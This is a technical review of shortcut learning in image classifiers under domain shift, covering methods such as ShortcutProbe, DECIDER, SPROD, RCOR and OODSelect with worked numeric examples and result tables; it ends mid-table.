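The researchers tested three transformers with the same architecture on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. One had trained with labels, and the other two had started with self-supervised training, one with DINO and the other as a masked autoencoder (MAE). The researchers excluded 11,221 images whose boxes covered more than 160 tokens. All three networks were right on 26,317 of the remaining images, and at least one was wrong on 12,458, which the table calls misclassified.

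| Index | Images | Trained with labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Maximum | Misclassified | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Average | Correct | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Average | Misclassified | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that correct predictions depend less on spurious features. The maximum index fits this conclusion, as it was higher on misclassified images for all three networks, but the average index was higher on them only for DINO. Both correct and misclassified images also varied widely in their maximum index. For the network trained with labels, its standard deviation was 0.76 on correct images and 1.64 on misclassified ones, larger than the means.

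Object size explains part of the pattern. For boxes of up to 40 tokens, the same network's maximum index was 0.88 on correct images and 1.63 on misclassified ones. For boxes of more than 120 tokens, it was 0.51 on correct images and 0.39 on misclassified ones. The overall averages imply that small boxes were more common among the misclassified images, which would raise their index even if the networks used context equally in both groups.

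A small box also raises the maximum index for a statistical reason. If a box contains 20 tokens, 176 lie outside it, and the largest of 176 random fluctuations will usually exceed the largest of 20. The index can therefore rise above 1 even when the model uses no shortcut.

The index is also harder to interpret for misclassified images, because it tracks confidence in the correct label, not in the label the network chose. If a network labels a cow on sand "camel", a high index shows that the weak support for "cow" came from outside the box, but it doesn't show that the sand produced "camel".

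The index also depends on how people drew the boxes. Among correctly classified images, "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the highest maximum indices for all three networks. The space bar's box leaves out the rest of the keyboard, which is a reasonable clue to what the bar is. In some pictures of rapeseed, the box surrounds a few plants in a field full of them, so the other plants count as background. For 12,419 images the researchers also had exact outlines. Using these instead of boxes usually changed the index by less than 0.05, but by more for diagonal or sparse objects.

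Because the method removes one token at a time, it is better at detecting small cues, such as a signature, than large ones, such as a pasture. If grass fills 120 tokens, removing one leaves 119, and the network's confidence may not change. Every grass token would then have an influence near zero, and both indices would be low even if the network relied entirely on the grass. The method can therefore miss the kind of context that most often differs between source and target domains.

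Removing the whole object at once avoids this problem. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) reads out a label score at each position in an image and checks whether the background still supports the label after the object is covered. For some ImageNet classes, the background nearly always did, in every architecture tested. The background scores for "bearskin", the tall fur hat worn by some soldiers, seemed to respond to military uniforms. The paper also suggests that some background cues are partly suppressed while the object is visible, so a strong response to a covered image can overstate how much the network normally uses the background.

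Kang and colleagues tested the indices on ImageNet without changing the domain. They also applied the method to mammograms and found a few examples in which influential tokens lay outside the breast. Neither test shows that a model is more likely to fail on images with a high index in a new setting.

### Searching for directions that different classes share

A heat map shows where evidence lies but can't separate two cues in the same place, such as an animal's shape and the tint of the light on it. Another approach examines the embedding that a network computes just before choosing a label. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) searches embeddings for what images of different classes have in common when they receive the same label.

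In an invented example, a network's embedding of an image contains two numbers, one for the animal's shape and one for grass. The network labels the image "cow" if their sum is positive and "horse" otherwise. A cow on grass has the embedding (2, 3) and a horse on grass has (−1, 3). The sums are 5 and 2, so the network labels both "cow".

Projection keeps only one direction of the embedding and sets the rest to zero. Keeping the shape direction gives 2 for the cow and −1 for the horse, so the network labels both correctly. Keeping the grass direction gives 3 for each, so the network labels both "cow", as it did with the full embedding. The grass direction reproduces the mistake as well as the correct answer, so ShortcutProbe would treat it as a possible shortcut.

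Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a shortcut may be a mixture of many of them. ShortcutProbe therefore learns a small set of K directions, the columns of a matrix A, and projects each embedding v onto them:

s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv

Training chooses A so that s alone leads to the label the network gave, whether or not the image belongs to that class. A second term keeps s close to v, so that the directions describe something present in the images. The search uses labelled images that the network didn't train on, because a network that has fitted its training images makes too few mistakes on them.

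After finding the directions, ShortcutProbe retrains only the network's last layer. It minimises

λ × error on the full embeddings / error on the projections

This rewards the new layer for labelling complete images correctly and for failing when given only the suspected shortcuts. The table shows worst-group and average accuracy.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
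|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% | 90.8% | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 83.4% | 95.2% | 91.4% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 22.0% | 75.0% | 90.8% | 79.0% |

The gains are large, but other methods that retrained on the same extra images achieved much of the same improvement. The best of these reached 90.3% on the worst group in Waterbirds, 77.8% in CelebA and 72.7% in CheXpert. On NICO, a set of animal photographs in which each class appears in an unfamiliar context at test time, ShortcutProbe raised accuracy from 75.9% to 90.5%, compared with 86.2% for the best of the other methods listed.

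Zheng and colleagues repeated the CheXpert experiment with random directions instead of learned ones, and retraining still improved accuracy for the worst group. Penalising the use of almost any small set of directions may therefore help, so the accuracy gains don't prove that ShortcutProbe had found the real shortcuts.

The search also can't distinguish context from a misleading core feature. If a network labels a cheetah "jaguar", the embeddings of the two animals may share a direction for spotted fur. ShortcutProbe would treat this direction as a shortcut, although the spots belong to the animals. To identify a direction as context, someone would have to change the images' backgrounds and check whether the embeddings move along that direction.

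### Where shortcuts sit in a network

ShortcutProbe uses only the final embedding, so it matters whether shortcuts are concentrated in one part of a network. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divided each of four types of network into six blocks of layers. They trained some blocks on clean data, in which context was not linked to the label, and others on skewed data, in which the label was strongly linked to a small handwritten digit in the corner of the image (CIFAR-10), the background (Waterbirds) or gender (CelebA). They then measured every network's error on clean test images.

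They used two measures for the early blocks:

encoding = error of the fully skewed network − error with clean early blocks and skewed later blocks

forgetting = error with skewed early blocks and clean later blocks − error of the fully clean network

"Clean" and "skewed" describe the data the blocks were trained on. Encoding measures how much the early blocks bias the later ones towards the shortcut. Forgetting measures how much information about the object the early blocks have lost, since later blocks can't recover it even when trained on clean data.

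A ResNet trained on clean Waterbirds images had an error of 2.1%, compared with 18.2% for one trained on strongly skewed images. When the first five blocks came from clean training and only the last layer was trained on skewed images, almost all of this increase disappeared. The last layer hardly learned the shortcut when the features it received did not favour it.

In the opposite arrangement, with five skewed blocks and a last layer trained on clean data, about a third of the rise in error remained, giving an error of about 7.5%. The skewed blocks had therefore kept much of the information about the birds, but the ordinary last layer had not used it. This helps explain why ShortcutProbe and similar methods can improve a network by retraining only its last layer, and why some of the problem may remain afterwards.

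No single block accounted for a shortcut in a small transformer trained on the CIFAR-10 digits. When the researchers changed one block at a time, the blocks' separate contributions to encoding added up to about 150% of the rise in error. The total can exceed 100% when several blocks are each necessary for the same shortcut, because the sum then counts the same errors more than once.

Where a network encoded a shortcut also depended on the shortcut. The transformer encoded the corner digit mostly in its second and third blocks, while all four networks encoded the CelebA shortcut mostly in the fifth block. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that methods targeting particular layers need to be adapted to the dataset and the network. When looking for shortcuts, a tester who examines only one layer may miss a shortcut encoded in another.

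The clean and skewed data differed only in the link between context and label, so this is strong causal evidence about how the networks learned. The method can explain how shortcuts form, but it requires a clean version of the training data and many new training runs, and it can't check a finished model for an unknown shortcut.

### Training a model to give better explanations

If a network's saliency map highlights the background, a developer could train the network until the map highlights the object. This is one form of explanation-guided learning, which adds a penalty to the usual training error:

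total error = classification error + λ × mismatch between the explanation and the object's outline

The penalty makes the map look better. It might do this by making the network rely on the object, or it might change the map while leaving the network's behaviour much the same.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested these possibilities with small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that usually went with the garment, or a tint over the whole picture. They compared four additions to ordinary training.

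| Addition | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Trains the network on the garment alone as well as the full picture |
| Uncertainty | Discourages confident answers when the garment is missing |
| Invariance | Penalises a saliency map for scores outside the garment |
| Alignment | Pushes the saliency map to match the garment's outline |

Invariance and alignment act on the explanation, while sufficiency and uncertainty change the training images. The researchers then tested the networks on images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label.

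Changing the explanation increased the share of the saliency map that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on the garment alone improved the maps less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, so the networks with the most convincing maps were not the ones whose accuracy improved most.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength λ for each addition that gave the highest accuracy on the same kind of shortcut-free test that they report. This affects the comparison between the four additions less, since all of them were tuned this way.

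To check what the networks used, the researchers gave them the garment without the shortcut and the shortcut without the garment:

foreground preference = accuracy on the garment alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone

Training on the garment alone shifted this measure towards the garment most reliably when the shortcut was a corner square or a strongly linked background. It worked less well for the tint, because the tint also covered the garment and so remained after the background was removed. This is a serious limitation for shifts between cameras or hospitals, which often affect the whole image.

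The researchers also measured fidelity, which is how well a saliency map matches the network's behaviour. They replaced parts of the image in the order the map ranked them. In a faithful map, the highest-ranked parts should affect the answer most. For the strongly linked backgrounds, training on the garment alone improved accuracy and foreground preference, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods they tried.

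When the corner square was most strongly linked to the label, combining all four additions made a ResNet more accurate, increased its reliance on the garment and moved its saliency maps towards the garment, but the maps' fidelity fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps shifted more than the network's behaviour did, so they no longer showed how much the network still responded to the square. Before this training, the maps could be highly faithful because they highlighted the square.

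## Flagging shortcut predictions when the true labels are unknown

Most of the tests described so far need a true label, an outline of the object or a person to study a heat map. A wildlife team with 100,000 new photographs from a coast has none of these for most of its images, so it needs an automatic score to pick out the predictions worth checking. The easiest score to compute is the model's own confidence.

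### Confidence after the context changes

In the two-cue example, training on the source domain makes the model give the ground more weight than the animal. Its confidence is accurate in that domain. In the target domain, the ground indicates the correct label only half the time, but the model still computes its confidence from the weights it learned in the source domain.

| Cues | Confidence | Accuracy in the source domain | Accuracy in the target domain |
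|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 99% | 99% | 85% |
| Conflict | 77% | 77% | 15% |

Conflicts also become more common, rising from 18.5% to 50% of images. Average confidence therefore drops only from 95% to 88%, while accuracy drops from 95% to 50%.

Confidence still helps somewhat here. If the team rejected every answer below 90% confidence, it would keep half of the target images, and the model would be right on 85% of those. But this depends on how strongly the ground predicted the label in the source images. If the ground had predicted the right label in 99% of them, the model would be 95% confident when the cues conflict. Those answers would pass the threshold, although only 15% of them would be right.

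A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Developers often repair poor calibration with temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Suppose the team had labels for some target images and chose a constant of 2.7. Confidence on images whose cues agree would fall from 99% to 85%, matching the model's accuracy, but confidence on images whose cues conflict would fall only to 61%. No constant can lower that confidence to the model's 15% accuracy on those images, because a model choosing between two labels is always at least 50% confident.

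Calibration under real shifts is better than this example might suggest. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks, with shifts such as camera-trap photographs from new places and chest X-rays from another hospital. Networks that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and averaging several networks helped further. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that calibration is far more stable under shift in recent vision models than in older ones.

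Choosing a repair in advance is harder. Roschewitz and colleagues found that methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it in the source domain. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven calibration methods on medical vision-language models before and after a shift. On retinal photographs, the two rankings had little or no relation for most models, and in some cases the methods that ranked higher before the shift tended to rank lower after it.

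Good average calibration can also hide shortcut failures. Suppose a model is 80% confident about every image, and is right on 95% of typical images and 20% of exceptions, such as cows on sand. If exceptions make up a fifth of the images, its overall accuracy is exactly 80%. The model is perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence can't be used to identify the images it is likely to get wrong.

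### Rejecting uncertain answers

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) measured how accuracy on such exceptions changes when a classifier withholds its least confident answers. Average accuracy on the answers it still gave rose in all five datasets. But on CelebA, accuracy on the worst group fell as the classifier withheld more answers, so within that group the more confident answers were more often wrong. On Waterbirds and a set of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

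They explain this with the margin, which is the confidence score when the answer is right and the negative of that score when it is wrong. The score is half the log-odds of the chosen label, so it is zero when that label has a probability of 50%. Suppose the margins in one group follow a bell curve centred on 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier is right on 93% of the group. If it withholds every answer with a score below 1, it is right on 99% of the remaining images. In another group, the curve has the same shape but is centred on −0.5. Accuracy there falls from 31% to 18%, because withholding uncertain answers removes most of the right ones and leaves the confident mistakes.

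Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a baseline that kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picked them at random, regardless of group. The real classifiers were less accurate than this baseline on the worst group. Even on a dataset of sentence pairs, where withholding answers steadily raised worst-group accuracy, accuracy on the other groups rose faster. When the researchers trained models to be about equally accurate on all groups, which requires group labels during training, the gaps shrank substantially and withholding answers helped every group.

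In the X-ray task, the classifier had to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model that relies on the tube fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, some of whom are still undiagnosed. A clinic that sends only low-confidence X-rays to a radiologist could miss these undiagnosed patients.

### Unfamiliar objects on familiar backgrounds

Out-of-distribution detection looks for images that differ from the training data, usually because they show an object from none of the classes the model was trained on. If a bird classifier is given a picture of a boat, the detector should reject it instead of letting the classifier label it as a kind of bird.

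Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether a familiar background makes an unfamiliar object harder to detect. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the type of bird matched the background in 50%, 70% or 90% of images. They then tested the networks on pictures of land and water without either type of bird, and on three unrelated datasets, two of assorted scenes (iSUN and LSUN) and one of house numbers (SVHN).

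Their detector used the energy score, which combines the network's raw scores for all labels and is high when at least one of them is high:

score = ln(sum of e^(raw score), over all labels)

They set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of ordinary test images, then counted how many unfamiliar images it also accepted (ideally none).

| Unfamiliar images | 50% agreement in training | 70% | 90% |
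|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water scenes | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| iSUN | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| LSUN | 22.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% |
| SVHN | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |

The detector missed far more of the familiar scenes than of the other images. On average, the classifier labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird", compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the backgrounds alone were enough to produce the labels.

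The table also shows that the link between background and label can't fully explain the detector's errors. At 50% agreement the background carries no information about the bird, yet the detector still accepted 60% of the land and water scenes, probably because they resemble the training pictures. The rise from 60% to 74% is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 12 to 13 points. The results for iSUN and LSUN are clearer evidence that a stronger link makes detection worse.

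Other detectors measure how far an image's embedding lies from those of the training images. One version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely each class is spread. At 70% agreement, it accepted 0.8% of the unrelated images but 69% of the familiar scenes.

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) obtained much better results with a method called SPROD (*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*). It averages the embeddings of each class into a prototype, then finds training images that lie closer to another class's prototype. These are often exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, so SPROD gives them prototypes of their own. It then reassigns every image to the nearest prototype of its class and recomputes the averages. It rejects a new image that is far from every prototype.

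The table gives each detector's AUC, which here is the probability that it scores a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one. All the unfamiliar images shared misleading features with the training classes. "Nearest neighbours" measures the distance to the closest training images.

| Dataset | Highest class probability | Nearest neighbours | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
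| UrbanCars | 38.5% | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| CelebA | 46.0% | 54.5% | 61.6% |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 79.7% | 79.7% | 82.1% |
| Spurious ImageNet | 83.1% | 77.4% | 85.3% |

On UrbanCars, the classifier was usually more confident about scenes without a car than about cars. Measuring distance instead of confidence fixed this. On Waterbirds, that change accounted for nearly all of the improvement, since simple nearest neighbours did about as well as SPROD. On CelebA, where the task is to name a hair colour and the unfamiliar images show bald men, SPROD still accepted 93.7% of the unfamiliar images when it accepted 95% of the familiar ones.

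These results aren't directly comparable with those of Ming and colleagues, who trained their networks on Waterbirds. Zohrabi and colleagues used embeddings from a network trained on other photographs, and found that training it further on Waterbirds generally made detection worse. A classifier's own embeddings may therefore work less well once it has learned the shortcut, but a user could run a separate network trained only on other photographs alongside it.

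Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025) change the training instead. In *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, they treat patches of background from the training images as if they were unknown objects and train the network to respond weakly to them. This might also reduce the network's reliance on background, but success at rejecting unknown objects wouldn't prove that it had.

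Even a perfect detector of unknown objects wouldn't flag a picture of a cow on sand that the model labels "camel", because "cow" is one of the classes the model was trained on.

### DECIDER and the second opinion

A more direct approach is to build a second classifier that relies on the object and look for images on which it disagrees with the original classifier. *DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) does this in four steps.

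1. Ask GPT-3, a language model, to list visual attributes of each class. For a cat, these include whiskers and pointy ears.
2. Train a second network with nearly the same design as the original. It takes the output of the original's early layers and produces an embedding that CLIP's text embeddings can be compared with. Its score for "cat" is the average or the highest similarity between the image and the cat attributes.
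3. Run both networks on each new image and measure how much their probabilities differ.
4. Flag the image if the difference exceeds a threshold.

The difference is a cross-entropy:

disagreement = −(sum, over all labels, of original probability × ln(second network's probability))

Suppose the original network, shown a cow on sand, gives 90% to "camel" and 10% to "cow", while the second network gives 20% and 80%. The disagreement score is −(0.9 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.8) = 1.47. If the second network gave the same probabilities as the original, the score would be 0.33. If both networks gave each label 50%, the score would be 0.69, even though they agree completely. The score therefore partly measures the original network's uncertainty, which may explain some of DECIDER's success.

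According to its project page, *DECIDER* uses labelled validation images to set the threshold so that the share of images left unflagged matches the classifier's accuracy on that set. The method needs no labels for new images, but the threshold may not remain suitable after a shift.

On Waterbirds, DECIDER flagged 61% of the classifier's errors and left 86% of its correct answers unflagged. The best competing score, based on how evenly the classifier spreads its probability, flagged 49% of errors and left 80% of correct answers unflagged. The Matthews correlation between flags and errors, which is 0 for random flags and 1 for perfect ones, was 0.46 for DECIDER and 0.28 for the competing score. On CelebA, DECIDER flagged 54% of errors, left 97% of correct answers unflagged and had a correlation of 0.49.

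For domain shift, Subramanyam and colleagues used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. DECIDER's correlation exceeded that of the best competitor in all four domains. It also found more errors when networks trained on photographs classified paintings, sketches and other drawings from two larger collections. That second comparison measures only the share of errors found, which any detector can raise by flagging more images. On heavily degraded photographs, for instance, DECIDER flagged 84% of errors but also 45% of correct answers, and its correlation was only slightly higher than the best competitor's (0.40 against 0.38).

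Detection depends on the quality of the attribute lists. Adding five attributes of the wrong class to each list lowered the correlation on Waterbirds from 0.45 to 0.34, and removing five relevant ones lowered it to 0.33. Taking input from the original network's later layers also made detection worse, which suggests that those layers had already lost some information about the object. Using CLIP as the second classifier worked poorly because its visual features differ so much from the original network's that the two disagree for reasons unrelated to the original's mistakes.

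The attribute lists don't guarantee that the second network is "debiased", as Subramanyam and colleagues call it. It learns from the same images as the original, so on Waterbirds it could reduce its training error by matching water with the text for "webbed feet". Good error detection is indirect evidence that it relies more on the bird. Giving both networks images of the same bird on land and on water would test this directly.

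DECIDER is also meant to explain its flags. It reduces the weight of individual attributes until the second network's prediction matches the original's. If the original labels a cat "dog" and the second network does the same only after the weight of "thin whiskers" is reduced, the researchers infer that the original gave whiskers too little weight. This shows how to make the second network reproduce the mistake, but the original may have made it for another reason, such as a kennel in the background.

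### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. It needs no attribute list, and disagreement among its members can serve as a warning. One common measure is

disagreement = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the members

where uncertainty is entropy, which is zero for a certain answer and highest when all labels are equally likely. Three networks that are each certain of a different label have the highest possible disagreement, ln 3 = 1.10. If all three are certain of "camel", the disagreement is zero, whether or not the animal is a camel.

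Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) found in *Trust Me, I Know the Way* that shortcuts can make the networks in an ensemble disagree strongly. They trained ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits into three groups, and a colour indicated the group in some or all of the training images. They then tested the ensembles on uncoloured zeros, which belonged to none of the groups. When colour was strongly linked to group in training, the networks were nearly certain of their answers but often chose different groups. Networks trained without colour gave a more varied mix of doubt and disagreement.

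The test removed the shortcut, so the members had no familiar colour to use. A misleading shortcut instead gives the same wrong signal to every member that has learned it. Wimmer and colleagues note that the members do not conflict if they all learn the same shortcut. They saw signs of this when a single coloured pixel was a perfect cue, as the members began to agree again later in training.

Hidayat (2026), in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis, measured how often predictions follow a misleading background. Hidayat placed digits on small photographs and gave each digit its own set of backgrounds, so the background alone identified the digit in training. The test used the same backgrounds but shuffled which digit each set went with:

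background-follow rate = share of predictions that name the digit the background went with in training

With one or two backgrounds per digit, the follow rate was close to 100% for both single networks and ensembles. The members must have agreed on nearly every wrong answer, so disagreement between them would not have revealed the errors. With eight backgrounds per digit, the shortcut was harder to learn, and the follow rate fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for an ensemble of eight, while accuracy rose from 71.3% to 88.4%. The ensemble's two figures add up to more than 100%, so some test images must have kept a background that matched their digit, and the follow rate includes some correct answers.

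The benefit also depended on how training error was measured. The largest gain from an ensemble was 5.3 points with cross-entropy, the usual measure for classifiers, and 17.1 points with squared error. In another comparison, one larger network outperformed an ensemble of two smaller ones with about the same total number of weights. Hidayat measured whether ensembles make fewer mistakes but did not test whether disagreement between their networks identifies the remaining ones. Subramanyam and colleagues tested this with five networks and found that DECIDER detected errors better than disagreement did on Waterbirds, CelebA and a dataset of cat and dog images.

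Developers can also train the ensemble members to disagree. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) does this with extra images, some of them synthetic, in which the cues no longer occur together. Some members then stop relying on the shortcut. But average accuracy on source data was lower when members disagreed more, and a user still has to find out which members rely on the object.

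### Correct answers reached through context

The studies above score detectors on how well they find errors or unknown objects, not shortcut predictions. These goals differ most when a model labels a cow correctly because it is standing on grass, since the prediction relies on a shortcut but involves neither an error nor an unknown object.

| Method | What triggers a flag | When it would flag this cow |
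|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Weak or conflicting evidence | If the animal itself looks more like another class |
| Out-of-distribution detection | An unfamiliar image | Rarely, since cows and grass are both familiar |
| DECIDER | A different answer from the second network | If the second network can't recognise the cow |
| Ensemble disagreement | Different answers from the members | If some members ignore the grass and misread the cow |

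All four methods depend on something in the picture being unfamiliar, unclear or contradictory. If the cow is easy to recognise and stands on grass, none of them is likely to flag the prediction, even if the model would fail if the cow were on sand. Detecting the model's reliance on the grass requires changing the image or looking inside the model. The token indices described earlier work on single images, but in their published form they need the true label and a box around the object.

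Standard scoring also counts a flag on a correct answer as a false alarm. In the invented coastal example from the beginning, a perfect shortcut detector flags 180 errors and 120 correct answers. Scored as an error detector, it finds 64% of errors and leaves 83% of correct answers unflagged, and its flags have a correlation of 0.47 with errors. DECIDER's figures on Waterbirds were 61%, 86% and 0.46. Such scores could come from either a moderately good error detector or an excellent shortcut detector.

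### Why rare shortcuts produce many false alarms

Suppose a detector flags 80% of shortcut predictions (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of other predictions unflagged (its specificity). The probability that a flagged prediction is a shortcut also depends on how common shortcut predictions are.

| Among 1,000 predictions | 30% are shortcuts | 5% are shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut predictions flagged | 240 of 300 | 40 of 50 |
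| Other predictions flagged | 70 of 700 | 95 of 950 |
| Total flags | 310 | 135 |
| Share of flags that are right | 77% | 30% |

The detector is equally good in both cases, but when shortcuts are rare, most flags fall on non-shortcut predictions because there are so many more of them. For 77% of flags to be correct when only 5% of predictions are shortcuts, specificity would have to rise from 90% to almost 99%.

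Even when single flags are unreliable, the total can be informative. If p is the share of shortcut predictions, then

p = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 135 flags in 1,000, this gives (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 5%. A team could use the formula to decide whether a new site deserves closer inspection, but it is valid only if the detector works as well at the new site as it did before. If specificity fell to 80%, the detector would flag 230 images, 17% of those flags would be right, and the formula would give a shortcut share of 19% even though the true share was still 5%.

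Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires knowing which predictions are shortcuts. Labels alone can't show this, so someone would have to run background swaps or similar tests on a random sample of images, including unflagged ones.

### When context is useful evidence

A flag for context use isn't necessarily a reason to reject a prediction. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) argues against treating every link between object and background as spurious. The background can help identify a bear that is partly hidden or a fungus that grows only in certain surroundings, and a model that ignores it loses evidence that an expert would use.

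Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, state the condition precisely. Context can improve the best possible prediction if it changes the probability of the label even after the model has taken the object into account. If object and context are independent given the label, the two kinds of evidence combine as

log-odds(label) = log-odds from object + log-odds from context − log-odds before seeing the image

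When the classes are equally common, the last term is zero, which leaves the weighted vote from the two-cue example. In that example, the model wrongly kept the ground's source weight of 2.94 in the target domain, where the correct weight is zero. With the correct weight in each domain, it would score 95% in the source and 85% in the target.

Stable Feature Boosting, an earlier method that Li and colleagues build on, estimates the new weight without labels. It uses the object rule's predictions as provisional labels and corrects for that rule's known error rate, using a formula of the same form as the one for the share of shortcuts. In the source domain, the object rule predicts "cow" for 81.5% of images with grass. The rule is right 85% of the time, so the corrected share of cows is (0.815 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.70 = 95%. In the target domain, it predicts "cow" for half of the images with grass,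 and the corrected share is 50%, so the method would stop using the ground.

This works only if the object rule stays equally reliable and the mix of classes doesn't change. If fog reduced the rule's accuracy to 70%, the method would estimate a context cue's accuracy at 76% when it was really 95%. Li and colleagues relax the assumption about the mix of classes and use the context to infer which kind of environment an image comes from. They report better results than earlier methods on standard tests. But their proof that object and context can be separated requires training data from several sufficiently different environments, so it doesn't apply to a model trained on data from only one hospital or camera site.

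Janouskova and colleagues use a simpler rule, RCOR, which needs no new training. A classifier labels the whole image and a crop of each box that an object detector proposes. RCOR then chooses between the best crop and the whole image by comparing their confidence, weighted by how strongly the detector responds to the boxes. If there is only one box, RCOR takes the more confident label. In one example, CLIP labelled a crop "plug" with 46% confidence and the whole image "car" with 80%, so RCOR correctly chose "car". In another, the crop was labelled "apple" with 99% confidence and the whole image "tennis ball" with 89%, so RCOR correctly chose "apple".

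The table shows accuracy for ConvNeXt networks. ObjectNet contains images of objects photographed at unusual angles and in unusual places. Spawrious contains synthetic images of dogs whose backgrounds change between training and testing, and FungiTastic contains images of fungi. For Spawrious and FungiTastic, the researchers trained the crop classifier on crops.

| Test images | Whole image | Object crop | RCOR |
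|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| CounterAnimal, common backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| CounterAnimal, unusual backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Spawrious | 37.9% | 94.3% | 83.0% |
| FungiTastic | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% |

Context helped with the fungi, where the crop alone did worse than the whole image. Elsewhere, much of the improvement may come from showing the object at a larger size rather than from handling context better. Cropping every picture to its centre, without looking for the object, scored 76.7% on CounterAnimal's unusual backgrounds and 37.5% on ObjectNet, almost as high as RCOR. Janouskova and colleagues also attribute part of the improvement to combining two predictions.

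On Spawrious, adding the whole image lowered the score by 11 points compared with using the crop alone. This is probably because RCOR relies on confidence, and a strong link between the ground and the label in the source images inflates confidence. In the two-cue example, when the cues conflict, the animal alone gives 85% confidence and the whole image gives 77%, so the rule would use the prediction based on the animal. If the ground had been right in 99% of source images, the whole image would give 95% confidence, and the rule would use the prediction based on the ground, making the same errors as before.

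Comparing the model's predictions on the crop and the whole image could also flag shortcuts. It would flag the car that CLIP recognised only from its surroundings, which an ideal error detector would not flag because the answer was correct. Janouskova and colleagues didn't test this use. The comparison would miss images in which the object and the background are each enough to produce the label, and a badly placed crop would cause false alarms.

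## Looking for warning signs before deployment

Flagging individual predictions helps once a model is in use. Before that, a developer has to decide whether to use the model, and often which of several versions to choose. Most developers rely on average accuracy, which can rise while accuracy on one kind of image falls.

### How an average hides a failing subgroup

Suppose three models label 1,000 target images of cows and camels. The animal stands on its usual ground in 800 of the images but not in the other 200.

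| Model | Source accuracy | Usual ground (800) | Unusual ground (200) | All target images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 80% | 70% | 78.0% |
| B | 90% | 88% | 60% | 82.4% |
| C | 95% | 96% | 50% | 86.8% |

A developer would choose C, which is the most accurate in the source domain and on the target images overall. But on images that show unusual ground, C is the least accurate of the three and does no better than guessing. If more than 44% of the target images showed unusual ground, A would be the most accurate overall.

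Researchers often find that models with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Some have taken this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are uncommon. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pattern also holds within parts of the target domain. In the example, the correlation between source and target accuracy is +1 when target accuracy is measured on all 1,000 images, but −1 when it is measured only on the 200 on unusual ground.

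Their method, OODSelect, searches for such subgroups without knowing what the images have in common.

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different networks on the source domain and measure each one's accuracy on new source images.
2. Record which target images each network labels correctly.
3. Choose how many target images to select, S, and give every image a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights to minimise: correlation(source accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²
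5. Check the correlation on networks that played no part in the selection.

The table shows the largest subgroup in which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. VLCS combines four collections of everyday photographs, Terra Incognita contains camera-trap images, and Camelyon contains tissue slides from five hospitals, two of which served as separate targets.

| Target images | Networks | All images | Largest subgroup | Share |
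|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| PACS sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |
| VLCS | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
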